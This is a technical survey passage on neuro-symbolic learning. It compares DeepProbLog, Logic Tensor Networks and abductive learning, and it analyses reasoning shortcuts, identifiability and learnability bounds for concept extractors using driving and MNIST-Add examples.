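Two logically equivalent rules can therefore train the network differently. The previous section rewrote "red light or pedestrian" as "red light, or no red light and a pedestrian" so that a circuit could add the alternatives. DeepProbLog gets 0.92 from both versions. Product logic gets 0.92 from the original but 0.902 from the rewritten rule, because "red light" now occurs twice. Its derivative for the red light rises from 0.8 to 0.96, while its derivative for the pedestrian falls from 0.1 to 0.01, so the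 ratio between them grows from 8 to 96. Rewriting the rule for clarity would make it harder for the network to learn to recognize pedestrians.

A network can satisfy a rule of the form "if a then b" by making b more true or a less true. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications* (2020) compares these two corrections with the classical inferences modus ponens (a holds, so b must) and modus tollens (b fails, so a must too). In product logic, the derivative of the rule's truth value is a with respect to b, and −(1 − b) with respect to a. If both values are 0.1, training pushes a down nine times as strongly as it pushes b up. Van Krieken and colleagues found a strong imbalance of this kind and designed a new family of implications to reduce it. In their experiments, the combinations of operators that improved learning most violated the usual laws of logic.

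Product logic also causes training problems when truth values are at their extremes. If two statements both have the value 0, the derivative of their product with respect to each is zero, so training can't correct the "and" that joins them. Badreddine and colleagues solve this by moving the values slightly away from 0 or 1 before applying the operators. Long rules can also make derivatives very small. With ten conditions at 0.5 each, the derivative of their product with respect to any one of them is 0.5⁹, or about 0.002. *Zero-Shot Conditioning of Score-Based Diffusion Models by Neuro-Symbolic Constraints* (2023) describes LogLTN, a 2023 extension that uses logarithms for better numerical stability. In this example, the derivative of the product's logarithm with respect to any one condition would be 2.

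### Prediction in two steps

At test time, a Logic Tensor Network first chooses the most probable combination of concepts, then the label that best satisfies the rules given that combination. Its answer can therefore differ from DeepProbLog's even when both models use the same extractor.

Suppose the extractor assigns a probability of 0.4 to a red light and 0.3 to a pedestrian. The Logic Tensor Network first picks the most probable combination, which is that neither is present (0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42). It then predicts "go" from that combination alone, which discards both risks. DeepProbLog adds up the probabilities of the other three combinations, gets 0.58 for "stop", and predicts "stop".

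The most probable combination might also break the rules whatever the label. For example, the extractor might predict that a light is both red and green when the background knowledge includes a rule that it can't be both. Marconato and colleagues note that a Logic Tensor Network may output an inconsistent prediction in such cases. Giunchiglia and colleagues (2024) developed a fuzzy-logic layer, CCN+, that guarantees consistent outputs.

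### Abductive learning

Abduction is reasoning from an observation to an explanation. Abductive learning, which Zhou described in 2019, uses it to produce concept labels for training:

1. The network predicts the most probable combination of concepts, c̄.
2. A reasoning program finds the combinations for which the rules give the correct label y.
3. From these it selects the combination ĉ that is closest to the prediction. Formally, ĉ minimises d(c̄, c′) over all c′ that satisfy the rules together with y, where d is a distance the developer chooses.
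4. The network trains on ĉ as if a person had annotated the image. Such a machine-made annotation is called a pseudo-label.

The procedure repeats as the network improves. At test time, the network predicts the concepts and the rules derive the label from them. Training needs only the pseudo-label, so gradients never pass through the rules. A developer can therefore use any solver and does not need fuzzy operators or circuits.

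A common distance is the number of concepts that differ. Suppose the extractor gives 0.4 to a red light and 0.3 to a pedestrian, and the correct label is "stop". The extractor predicts neither hazard, which would mean "go", so the program has to revise the prediction. Adding either a red light or a pedestrian changes one concept, while adding both changes two. The two single-concept repairs tie, so the choice between them depends on how the program breaks ties.

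If the program always broke ties by choosing the first concept on its list, and that concept was "red light", every hazard the network missed would become a red light in the training data. The network could then become the merged extractor from the first section. Random tie-breaking would avoid this bias, but many of the pseudo-labels would be wrong. A different distance could also break ties. If adding a pedestrian counted as half a change, the program would always add a pedestrian, which is just as arbitrary.

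The next table shows how one training step on this image would affect the two concepts under each method. The numbers show how strongly the step would raise or lower the network's scores before the sigmoid function, and a positive number means the concept becomes more probable.

| Method | Push on "red light" | Push on "pedestrian" |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog or semantic loss | +0.29 | +0.22 |
| Logic Tensor Network, product | +0.17 | +0.13 |
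| Logic Tensor Network, Gödel | +0.24 | 0 |
| Logic Tensor Network, Łukasiewicz | +0.24 | +0.21 |
| Abductive learning, tie goes to the red light | +0.60 | −0.30 |
| Abductive learning, tie goes to the pedestrian | −0.40 | +0.70 |

Only abductive learning lowers the value of one of the concepts, because it selects a single explanation. It does this even when there is no tie. On the original image, with values of 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian, the network's prediction "red light, no pedestrian" already explains the label "stop". That prediction becomes the pseudo-label, and training makes the network more confident in it. If the image shows a pedestrian and no red light, training moves both values in the wrong direction.

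Abductive training can reduce the damage by keeping all the possible explanations and weighting them by their probability, as A³BL does (He et al., 2024). In the example, the three combinations that mean "stop" have probabilities of 0.28, 0.18 and 0.12. After rescaling these to sum to 1, the training target is about 0.69 for a red light and 0.52 for a pedestrian, which raises the predicted probability of both concepts. Gao and Jiang (2026), in *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning*, show that this weighted version follows the gradient of the semantic loss, apart from a constant factor. It therefore pushes the concepts in the same way as the first row of the table, and abductive training no longer differs from probabilistic training.

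Having many possible explanations can also make training unstable. A sum of two four-digit numbers can have up to 10,000 readings, only one of which is right. *Curriculum Abductive Learning* (2025) argues that better selection alone can't fix this instability, and that training should also manage the size and structure of the candidate set. A developer can also start from a better network. The general procedure in *Adaptive Data-Knowledge Alignment in Genetic Perturbation Prediction* (2025), which applies abductive learning to genetics, begins with a network pretrained on labelled data, so its first predictions are not random.

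### Which explanation training selects

Gao and Jiang studied what happens when several explanations fit the labels equally well. They arranged photographs of birds and cats in groups of four and trained a network using only the number of cats in each group. In one experiment, there were 9,216 ways to label all 24 photographs as birds or cats and still match every count.

They trained a simple classifier on fixed image features, with soft abductive targets. For each starting point, they compared four versions of the update rule that differed only in the directions in which the classifier learned fastest. All 96 runs matched the counts, but 93 mislabelled at least one photograph. From every starting point, the four versions produced four different sets of labels, and two of these sets typically disagreed on 10 of the 24 photographs. The supervision was the same each time, so the optimiser's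 geometry determined which photographs the classifier labelled "cat".

Routine choices, such as which optimiser to use, can have a similar effect. Gao and Jiang also trained complete networks on 1,024 photographs with two standard optimisers, SGD and Adam. In 28 cases, both optimisers matched every count when started from the same initial network. The resulting concept labels differed in all 28, with a median of 90 disagreements. Across the 60 successful runs, each additional percentage point of mislabelled training photographs was associated with a loss of about one percentage point in concept accuracy on new photographs, compared with a network trained on the true labels.

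These mistakes can also become permanent. In Gao and Jiang's model, if any two valid explanations differ in at least two labels, training can no longer change any concept label once the network's probability of satisfying all the constraints together exceeds one half. To change one photograph's label, the network would have to pass through a point where both possible labels had a probability of one half. With the other labels fixed, at most one of those two labels could be valid, so the total probability of a valid explanation would be at most one half at that point. Training in this model never lowers that total, so the network can't reach that point.

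The proof assumes fixed features, exact abduction and small enough steps over the full dataset. Under those conditions, Gao and Jiang tried 288 changes to the update rule after the threshold, and none altered a label. The guarantee doesn't cover the driving rule, where "red light only" and "red light and pedestrian" both mean "stop" and differ in one concept. In that case, as the previous section showed, the signal about the pedestrian fades as the network becomes certain of the red light.

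### Cost, local optima and valid outputs

The table compares the families, including the semantic loss, which uses the probabilistic sum only in training.

| | Main work in training | Must the rules be differentiable? | Can the label contradict the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | sum over combinations, usually through a circuit | yes | no |
| Semantic loss | the same sum | yes | yes |
| Logic Tensor Networks | evaluation of a fuzzy formula | yes | yes, if the most probable concepts break the rules |
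| Abductive learning | search for the closest valid combination | no | no |

According to Marconato and colleagues, Logic Tensor Networks and abductive learning can need less computation than probabilistic methods because they don't have to sum over all combinations. This is clearly true of the driving rule, which a fuzzy model evaluates with one operation per "or", however many hazards it lists. The advantage is less obvious for addition, because the rule that Badreddine and colleagues wrote for MNIST-Add averages over every pair of digits that gives the correct sum, the same pairs whose probabilities DeepProbLog adds up. An abductive program may also have to search a very large set of candidates. Any saving in computation therefore depends on the rule and how the developer writes it.

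Marconato and colleagues also state that fuzzy-logic and abductive methods, which need less computation, tend to be more susceptible to local optima. They cite Badreddine and colleagues, who report a one-in-five failure rate for Logic Tensor Networks. This supports the claim for that method, but they give no equivalent count for DeepProbLog. The claim is plausible because Gödel operators and hard pseudo-labels both favour one interpretation early in training. But probabilistic training can get stuck as well. Gao and Jiang built a task from pairs of animal photographs and cat counts, in which only the true concepts satisfied every count. Some pairs showed two animals of the same kind, so the count revealed both labels. The others showed a cat and a bird, and a count of one cat doesn't reveal which photograph shows the cat.

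When the mixed pairs had a weight of 0.90 in the loss, all 96 runs learned the correct labels. At a weight of 0.98, 25 runs got all 256 labels backwards and stayed that way, even though their predictions violated every same-kind count. These runs used soft targets, which follow the semantic loss, so a network trained directly on that loss with the same weights and optimiser would have failed in the same way. This failure isn't a reasoning shortcut, because the wrong concepts don't reproduce the labels.

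### Why the families share their deterministic shortcuts

The families can produce different outputs only when the extractor is uncertain about the concepts. If it gives all its probability to one combination of concepts, every truth value is 0 or 1, and the three fuzzy logics agree with ordinary logic. DeepProbLog's sum has only one term left, and an abductive model applies the rules to the same combination, so all of them output the label that the rules assign to that combination.

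Suppose a concept extractor is certain of its concepts but has swapped red lights and pedestrians, which leaves every label correct. The loss is then zero for both DeepProbLog and a Logic Tensor Network, and an abductive model returns the prediction unchanged as the pseudo-label. The correct extractor gets the same results, so none of the three methods favors it over the swapped one.

The "there exists" operator is a partial exception. In the MNIST-Add example with two possible readings, a network that is certain of one reading gets a truth value of only 0.5 at p = 1, because the other reading lowers the average. But 0.5 is the highest value the rule can reach for that label, and the network gets it whichever reading it chooses.

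Every deterministic shortcut available to one family is therefore available to the others, as the next section derives formally. Changing the architecture can affect which shortcut the network finds and how often, as the pushes on the two driving concepts suggest, but it can't remove a shortcut from the task.

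## When do labels and rules determine the concepts?

Labels and rules determine the concepts when every wrong reading of the concepts produces at least one wrong label in training. This depends on the rules, the training data, the training objective and what the extractor can learn. For small tasks, one can check this by counting the wrong readings that still fit all the labels.

### Concept remappings

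A concept remapping is a function α that maps each combination of true concepts, g, to the combination the model outputs, α(g). A correct extractor has α(g) = g for every g. The two faulty extractors from the driving task have the following remappings.

| True concepts | Correct extractor | Swapped extractor | Merged extractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| pedestrian | pedestrian | red light | red light |
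| red light | red light | pedestrian | red light |
| both | both | both | red light |

There are finitely many remappings, even though a network can compute infinitely many functions of the pixels. For example, two yes-or-no concepts have four combinations and therefore 4⁴ = 256 remappings. Marconato and colleagues proved in 2023 that, if each image determines its true concepts, every remapping corresponds to exactly one extractor that is certain of its output and gives the same output for all images with the same true concepts.

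Real extractors often give uncertain outputs, or classify some images of pedestrians correctly and others incorrectly. Then α(g) is a probability distribution over combinations, obtained by averaging the extractor's output over all images whose true concepts are g. The count below covers only deterministic remappings, which assign a single combination to each g.

Let β(c) be the label that the rules assign to a combination c, and let S be the set of true combinations in the training data. A remapping fits the data if it preserves the label of every combination in S. In the version of the formula that Marconato and colleagues give in their 2026 overview,

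number of deterministic shortcuts = Σ 1[β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in S] − 1.

The sum runs over every deterministic remapping α that the extractor can learn, and the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The final −1 removes the correct remapping, which always satisfies the condition. A task has deterministic shortcuts whenever the count exceeds zero. The overview's text gives the threshold as "greater than 1", which was right for the 2023 version of the formula because that version also counted the correct remapping.

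The count is the same for DeepProbLog, Logic Tensor Networks and abductive learning, because the formula applies β only to definite combinations of concepts, on which these model families agree. The formula doesn't strictly cover models trained with the semantic loss, because they have no separate inference layer, but according to the overview, deterministic shortcuts behave essentially the same way in these models in practice.

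### Counting shortcuts in small tasks

The XOR of two bits is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, so 00 and 11 have the label 0, and 01 and 10 have the label 1. If all four combinations occur in training and the extractor is unrestricted, a remapping can send each combination to either of the two with the same label. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 remappings that fit the labels, of which 15 are shortcuts.

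With OR, only 00 has the label 0, and the other three combinations have the label 1. A remapping that fits the labels must map 00 to itself, but it can map each of the other three to any of those three. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 remappings. One changes nothing, and the other 26 are shortcuts. The driving rule without the green light is an OR, and the swapped and merged extractors are two of the 26 shortcuts.

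If M combinations share a label, that label multiplies the number of fitting remappings by Mᴹ, so the total can grow very quickly. If the driving task also includes the green light, which the rule doesn't use, there are two combinations for "go" and six for "stop", and the number of shortcuts rises from 26 to 2² × 6⁶ − 1 = 186,623.

A per-object extractor has far fewer options. If it reads each bit from its own image and uses the same function for both, it can only keep the bits, flip them, always output 0, or always output 1. The two constant functions give every input the same label, so they fail under both XOR and OR. Flipping both bits preserves every label under XOR, which leaves one shortcut, but under OR it turns 00 into 11 and changes the label, so there are none.

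The table adds two more rules and a column for extractors that must give different outputs for different combinations. It assumes that every combination occurs in training.

| Label | Shortcuts, unrestricted extractor | Shortcuts, one-to-one remappings only | Shortcuts, per-object extractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the first bit plus the second | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| XOR of two bits | 15 | 3 | 1 |
| OR of two bits | 26 | 5 | 0 |
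| Sum of two digits | about 5 × 10⁷⁸ | about 10⁴⁹ | 0 |

As the last row shows, the earlier statement that full MNIST-Add has no deterministic shortcuts is true only for a per-object extractor. A network that processed both images together could swap the two digits, or classify a 3 and a 5 as two 4s. A per-object extractor can't do this, because training also includes pairs of identical digits. If the extractor gives two 4s the same label and the labels must add up to 8, each label has to be 4.

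The zero for OR doesn't apply to real driving scenes. A per-object extractor needs a separate piece of input for each concept, but a dashcam image shows the lights and the pedestrians together.

### Four causes of shortcuts

Marconato and colleagues derived four causes of shortcuts from the parts of the formula: the rules, the coverage of the training data, the training objective and the family of functions the extractor can learn. Each part also suggests a way to reduce the count, and later sections compare these remedies.

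**The rules** determine β, and therefore which combinations a remapping can exchange without changing a label. In the table, "twice the first bit plus the second" gives each combination its own label, so no combinations can be exchanged. No rule can do this when there are more combinations than labels. In the full BDD-OIA task, four yes-or-no actions allow at most 16 labels for more than two million combinations of concepts. If the training data covered all of these combinations, many would share a label, and an unrestricted extractor could confuse the ones that do.

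**Training coverage** determines S. Every combination in S is a condition that the remapping must meet. The tiny MNIST-Add training set from the first section has two examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. Ten pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, and the two examples have no digit in common, so a per-object extractor can read the four digits in 10 × 6 = 60 ways. All but one of these are wrong. (The formula also counts the possible readings of the six digits that never occur in training, which would multiply the 60 by a million.)

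Adding the example 5 + 5 = 10 forces the extractor to read 5 correctly. The first example then forces it to read 4 correctly, which leaves only the six readings of 3 and 2. Adding 5 + 3 = 8 forces it to read 3 correctly, and therefore 2 as well.

More coverage helps here because the extractor has to read a 5 the same way in every example. If it could read each pair of images as a whole, the new examples would not limit how it reads the old ones. The four pairs would have 10, 6, 9 and 9 possible readings, or 4,860 combinations, only one of which is correct.

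**The training objective** determines the condition inside the bracket. The condition requires only correct labels because the standard objective rewards nothing else. An additional term can make it stricter. For example, a reconstruction loss requires the model to reproduce the image from its concepts, which is difficult if two different scenes have the same concepts. Ideally, only one-to-one remappings remain. For the driving rule without the green light, this would reduce the number of shortcuts from 26 to 5. It would rule out the merged extractor but not the swapped one, which still assigns different concepts to different scenes.

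**The extractor family** determines which remappings are in the sum. Most of the theory assumes that the network can learn any function from images to concepts. This makes the count a worst case, since a real network's architecture may prevent it from learning some of them. The last column of the table shows how much a single restriction can matter.

### When eliminating deterministic shortcuts is enough

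A count of zero rules out only deterministic shortcuts, and an extractor might still fit every label by spreading its probability over several wrong combinations. Bortolotti and colleagues (2025) proved an identifiability theorem that excludes this possibility under certain assumptions. "Identifiability" means that the data and the model's assumptions leave only one solution. As Marconato and colleagues present it in the 2026 overview, the theorem has four assumptions:

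1. The true concepts contain all the information in the input that matters for the label, and the labels follow from them by the rules.
2. Each input determines its true concepts with certainty.
3. The rules assign exactly one label to each combination of concepts.
4. The inference layer satisfies a condition called extremality.

The theorem also assumes unlimited data and an inference layer that follows ordinary logic whenever the concepts are certain. Under its assumptions, if there are no deterministic shortcuts, every model that reaches the maximum likelihood has learned the true concept extractor.

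Extremality means that a model can't benefit from spreading probability across combinations of concepts that imply different labels. Suppose DeepProbLog gives a probability of 0.7 to the digits 0 and 1, and 0.3 to the digits 0 and 2. The sum 1 then has a probability of 0.7 and the sum 2 has 0.3, whereas putting all the probability on either pair would give its sum a probability of 1. Spreading probability across combinations that imply the *same* label doesn't lower that label's probability. If a model gives a probability of 1 to the road containing a red light or a pedestrian, "stop" also has a probability of 1, however the model divides the probability between the two.

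The theorem follows fairly directly from this, at least for probabilistic models. As the first section noted, an extractor that reaches the maximum likelihood gives probability only to combinations with the correct label. If one of those combinations were wrong, another extractor could always choose it and still fit every label. That extractor would be a deterministic shortcut, but the count shows that there are none.

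Extremality holds for DeepProbLog and the semantic loss. According to the overview, it also holds for Logic Tensor Networks whose operators are based on t-norms, the standard family of fuzzy "and" operators. Łukasiewicz logic seems to be an exception. For example, an even mixture of "both hazards", which means "stop", and "neither hazard", which means "go", gives each hazard a value of 0.5. Łukasiewicz logic adds these values for an "or", so "red light or pedestrian" is fully true, just as it would be if the model were certain of both hazards.

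The second assumption is probably the hardest to meet outside benchmarks. Some handwritten digits could be either a 4 or a 9, and a parked van can hide a pedestrian. In such cases even a perfect extractor should be uncertain, and the theorem doesn't apply.

If the count is above zero, the uncertain solutions are mixtures of the deterministic ones. Marconato and colleagues showed in 2023 that, for probabilistic models under the first three assumptions, this is true of every extractor with the maximum likelihood, and the deterministic extractors in the mixture also reach that maximum. Two deterministic solutions are enough to produce infinitely many mixtures.

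DeepProbLog can't represent all of these mixtures, because it treats the concepts as independent. For example, "either a red light or a pedestrian, with equal probability" would require a probability of 0.5 for each, but then a clear road would have a probability of 0.25, and the probability of "stop" would fall to 0.75. If the third assumption fails, so that the rules allow several labels for one combination of concepts, there can also be uncertain solutions that are not mixtures of deterministic ones. These may even be the only solutions.

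### Low label error doesn't always mean low concept error

The identifiability theorem describes models that fit unlimited data perfectly. Statistical learning theory covers finite data and imperfect models, where the question is whether low label error guarantees low concept error.

Yang and colleagues (2024) concluded that labels and rules do not determine the concepts when the extractor is unrestricted. Their analysis, which Marconato and colleagues summarise in the overview, uses knowledge complexity. This measure counts the combinations of concepts that contradict each label, then averages the counts over the labels in the data. If there are N combinations in total, the maximum is N − 1, reached when each label is consistent with only one combination.

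In the driving task without the green light, N is 4. The label "go" contradicts three combinations and "stop" contradicts one. If the two labels are equally common, the knowledge complexity is 2, below the maximum of 3.

Yang and colleagues proved that whenever the complexity is below the maximum, some extractor has zero label loss and a concept loss that grows without limit. The concept loss here is −ln of the probability the extractor gives the true combination. For example, on an image with only a pedestrian, the swapped extractor gives the true combination a probability close to zero, so the loss on that image can be arbitrarily large. Being confidently wrong about a single type of scene is enough to make the loss unlimited, so an extractor with unlimited loss may still get some concepts right.

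The theorem guarantees only that such an extractor exists among all possible functions, and it also applies to MNIST-Add. With random digits, a sum contradicts 93.3 of the 100 digit pairs on average, and the maximum is 99. Yet a per-object extractor has no shortcuts on that task. A low knowledge complexity is therefore a sign that the rules alone may allow shortcuts, but whether a model can learn them depends on its extractor.

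### A guarantee for per-object extractors

Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023), in *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision*, proved a positive result for per-object extractors. In their setting, each training example consists of k objects, such as k images of digits, and the same classifier predicts the concept for each object. The learner sees only a label computed from the k true concepts. Wang and colleagues asked when such labels are enough to learn the concepts, whatever the distribution of the objects.

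Their condition, k-unambiguity, applies to examples in which all k objects have the same concept. A rule is k-unambiguous if any two such examples with different concepts have different labels. (Wang and colleagues call this M-unambiguity, where M is the number of objects.) Addition satisfies the condition because k copies of a digit d add up to k × d, which is different for every digit. Multiplication and OR also satisfy it, but XOR doesn't, because 00 and 11 both have the label 0.

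The condition is necessary because the guarantee must hold for every distribution, including one that contains a single image. Every training example then consists of copies of that image. If the classifier misclassifies it and the resulting label is still correct, nothing in the data can correct the mistake.

The condition is also sufficient, though this is less obvious. Suppose the classifier reads 4s as 9s, and a randomly drawn image is a misread 4 with probability q. If the k images in an example are drawn independently, all of them are misread 4s with probability qᵏ. The rules then receive k 9s instead of k 4s, and k-unambiguity ensures that the label is wrong. The label error is therefore at least qᵏ, so q is at most the k-th root of the label error. Adding up all the possible confusions gives Wang and colleagues' bound, which states that the concept error is at most a constant times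 the k-th root of the label error.

From this they derived how many training examples are enough. Let n be the number of possible concept values, ε the concept error the developer will accept, δ the acceptable probability of failure, and d the Natarajan dimension, a measure of how flexible the classifier is. Suppose that some classifier in the family fits the labels perfectly and that training finds one with no errors on m examples. Its concept error is then below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

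m ≥ C · n²ᵏ⁻²/εᵏ · [d · ln(6nkd) · ln(n²ᵏ⁻²/εᵏ) + ln(1/δ)],

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the task.

At a concept error of 1%, the factor n²ᵏ⁻²/εᵏ is 10⁶ for two digits and 10¹⁴ for four. The bound gives a number of examples that is sufficient in the worst case, so training may need fewer.

Many rules also allow a much better bound. A rule is 1-unambiguous if there is a position where changing the concept always changes the label, whatever the other concepts are. Addition is 1-unambiguous because changing one digit always changes the sum, but multiplication isn't, since 0 × 1 × 1 and 0 × 1 × 2 are both 0. For rules that are both 1-unambiguous and k-unambiguous, the factor falls to 1/ε when ε is small enough. At a concept error of 1%, the factor is 100 however many digits there are.

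### Why MNIST-EvenOdd still has shortcuts

Some addition tasks have shortcuts even with a per-object extractor, although Wang and colleagues' result seems to guarantee that any addition task is learnable. One such task is MNIST-EvenOdd, a benchmark designed to produce shortcuts. Its training set has only eight kinds of sum, four with even digits (0 + 6 = 6, 2 + 8 = 10, 4 + 6 = 10 and 4 + 8 = 12) and four with odd digits (1 + 5 = 6, 1 + 9 = 10, 3 + 7 = 10 and 3 + 9 = 12).

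Suppose the extractor reads 4 as some digit a. To get the sums right, it must then read 6 as 10 − a, 8 as 12 − a, 2 as a − 2 and 0 as a − 4. These are all valid digits if a is from 4 to 9, so the even digits have six possible readings. The odd digits also have six by the same argument. That makes 36 readings, 35 of them wrong, which agrees with the count in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*.

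The difference lies in how the examples are sampled. Wang and colleagues assume that the objects in each example are independent draws from the same distribution. If 4s and 9s can both occur, enough training data will include a pair of 4s, a pair of 9s, and a 4 with a 9. MNIST-EvenOdd violates this assumption because the second digit depends on the first, and a digit never appears with itself. Adding two examples, 4 + 4 = 8 and 9 + 9 = 18, would fix both groups and remove all 35 shortcuts.

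Including 4 + 9 = 13 in training instead would link the two groups but help less. The reading of 4 would then determine the reading of 9, but six readings would still fit, and five of them would be wrong.

### Learnability as a puzzle with one solution

He and Li (2025), in *A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, criticise Wang and colleagues' condition because it requires examples whose concepts are all the same to be valid inputs, but such examples are often invalid in practice. A Sudoku row, for instance, can't contain nine 4s. He and Li instead derive their condition from the training examples.

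They assume that the network already groups images correctly, so that two images get the same reading exactly when they show the same concept. Pretraining can bring a network close to this. Under this assumption, the network only has to learn which concept each group represents. The training examples form a constraint satisfaction problem. If an image pair labelled 0 shows two members of the same group, that group must be the 0s. If another pair, labelled 1, shows a 0 and a member of a second group, the second group must be the 1s, and so on.

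He and Li prove that a task is learnable in this sense if the puzzle has exactly one solution, and unlearnable otherwise. The result covers both probabilistic and abductive models, because any model that minimises either type of loss also minimises the number of examples whose concepts contradict the label. For learnable tasks, the concept error is at most ε if the number of examples is greater than

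(1/κ) · ln(B/ε),

where B is a constant that depends on the task and κ is a positive constant that depends on the data distribution. This grows much more slowly than Wang and colleagues' bound as ε shrinks. But the two are not directly comparable, since He and Li assume that the network has already solved much of the perceptual problem.

If the puzzle has several solutions, He and Li measure how much they disagree. With unlimited data, the expected concept error is at most d/L, where L is the number of concepts and d is the number on which the solutions differ. For example, the benchmark MNIST-Half uses the digits 0 to 4 and the sums 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The first two sums determine 0 and 1, but the extractor could read the digits 2, 3 and 4 correctly, or as 3, 2 and 3, or as 4, 1 and 2. The solutions disagree on three of the five digits, so the bound is 0.6. Both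 wrong solutions reach it if all five digits are equally common, since each gets all three disputed digits wrong.

For MNIST-EvenOdd, the solutions disagree on all ten digits. The bound is then 1, which says nothing.

He and Li's puzzle includes only concepts and combinations in the training distribution. As Marconato and colleagues point out, a guarantee of this kind rules out every shortcut only if the training data cover all combinations of concepts. Otherwise, an extractor could have low concept error in training and still misread a combination that was missing from the training data.

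### Why checking for swaps isn't enough

A developer checking a task for shortcuts might start by looking for pairs of concepts that could be swapped, such as red lights and pedestrians. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino examine whether this check is sufficient. They call a task shortcut-free if only the intended reading satisfies its constraints. Most of their results cover only one-to-one readings, in which different concepts always get different names.

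MNIST-Half has two wrong readings, and each gives the same name to two digits (3 in one reading and 1 in the other). Requiring readings to be one-to-one therefore removes both shortcuts. In MNIST-EvenOdd, the same requirement reduces the number of shortcuts from 35 to 1.

Takemura and colleagues call a set of constraints discriminative if swapping two concept values in a valid reading never produces another valid reading. Every shortcut-free task has this property because the intended reading is the only valid one, and swapping two values gives a different reading.

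Discriminative constraints can still allow shortcuts. Suppose there are three kinds of image, with the intended readings 0, 1 and 2. The rules require the second value to be one more than the first and the third to be one more than the second, counting in a circle so that 0 follows 2. The intended reading (0, 1, 2) fits, but so do (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1). Swapping any two values in any of these readings breaks a rule, so the constraints are discriminative, but the task still has two shortcuts, each of which changes all three values at once.

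The one remaining shortcut in MNIST-EvenOdd exchanges 0 with 5, 1 with 6, 2 with 7, 3 with 8 and 4 with 9. All the training sums stay correct if the extractor makes all five exchanges, but not if it makes only one. A developer who tested swapping each pair of digits separately would therefore miss the shortcut.

In another of Takemura and colleagues' examples, the constraints fall into separate groups, as they do in the tiny MNIST-Add training set. Four kinds of image have the intended readings 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the only constraints are that the first and last add up to 3 and the middle two also add up to 3. Eight one-to-one readings satisfy these constraints, because the two values in each group can be swapped and the groups can exchange their pairs of values. Linking the groups would prevent independent changes, but the circular example shows that a task can have shortcuts even when its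 constraints link all the concepts. Takemura and colleagues leave open which general conditions would guarantee a single solution.

Without such a condition, each task has to be checked individually. A single wrong reading that fits all the constraints proves that a task has shortcuts, and is easy to verify. Proving that none exists is coNP-complete, so no known method is efficient in the worst case. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, which makes it as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. Software can still do both for many small tasks.

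A few concept labels can replace a proof if someone can list the readings that fit. Takemura and colleagues show that choosing among R readings takes at least log R / log r labels, rounded up, where r is the number of concept values. It never takes more labels than there are disputed concepts. In the circular example, one label is enough because it fixes the whole rotation. The example with four kinds of image has eight readings and four values, so it needs at least two labels. Two are enough because learning that the first kind is a 0 leaves two readings, and a label for either of the middle kinds decides between them.

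## What changes when the rules are learned too?

When a model learns its rules as well as its concepts, the labels have to determine both, so many more wrong solutions fit. But some apparent mistakes become harmless. A model that reads every 4 as "0" can still be entirely correct if its rules treat "0" as 4. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) describe such a model by two functions, the concept remapping α from the previous section and β, which now stands for the learned rules and assigns a label to each combination of concepts. The training labels constrain only the combined result of the two.

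### Concept bottleneck models

Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020. A neural network predicts the concepts, and a simple classifier, often a single linear layer, predicts the label from the concepts alone. In the driving task, let r be 1 if there is a red light and p be 1 if there is a pedestrian, and 0 otherwise. The linear layer could calculate 2r + 2p − 1 and output "stop" if the result is positive. A developer can read these weights, and a user can correct a wrong concept and get a new label. On bird identification and X-ray grading, Koh and colleagues found that the models were about as accurate as ordinary networks and that correcting concepts at test time made them more accurate.

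Koh and colleagues trained the concepts on annotations, which determine what each concept means. Other versions take their concept labels from vision-language models (covered in a later section) or use no concept labels. Without them, the model might learn the first concept in reverse, so that r′ is 1 when there is *no* red light. If the layer then learns −2r′ + 2p + 1, it still predicts every label correctly. Under a fixed rule, the same reversal would make the car stop on a clear road, so training would correct it.

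The form of the layer limits which rules the model can learn. A linear layer can represent "red light or pedestrian", but it can't determine whether the sum of two digits is odd, because the effect of each digit depends on the other. For their digit tasks, Bortolotti and colleagues therefore used a layer with a separate weight for each pair of digits.

It is unclear whether a simpler layer would lead to better concepts. According to Bortolotti and colleagues, Goyal and colleagues (2025) proved that a variant of the bottleneck model can recover the intended concepts from labels alone if training includes a sparsity penalty, which discourages unnecessary connections. But Bortolotti and colleagues expect that such a penalty would make their own model merge more concepts on the full BDD-OIA task, though they haven't tested this.

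### Learning concepts from questions

The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner, which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2019, works with a different rule for every question. Each training example is an image, a question in English and the answer. A parser translates the question into a short program. For example, "What shape is the red object?" becomes a program that selects the red objects and then reports their shape. The visual part of the model computes a vector for each object and compares it with a learned vector for "red". The closer the two vectors are, the higher the probability the model assigns to the object being red.

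The program runs on these probabilities, so training can adjust the concept vectors by gradient descent. The choice of program is discrete and has no gradient, so Mao and colleagues trained the parser by reinforcement learning, which makes a program more likely if it led to the right answer. They began training with simple questions about scenes with few objects. On CLEVR, a dataset of questions about computer-generated 3D objects, the model reached 98.9% accuracy without any annotated programs.

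Questions like these probably leave less room for shortcuts than a single driving rule, because many of the answers name concepts. If a scene has only one sphere, the answer "red" to the question "What colour is the sphere?" is almost a concept label. Other questions combine the same concepts in new ways, which rules out many wrong interpretations. Biased images could still allow shortcuts. If every red object in training were a cube and every cube were red, the model could use "red" for the shape and "cube" for the colour, and the mistake would go unnoticed until a red sphere appeared.

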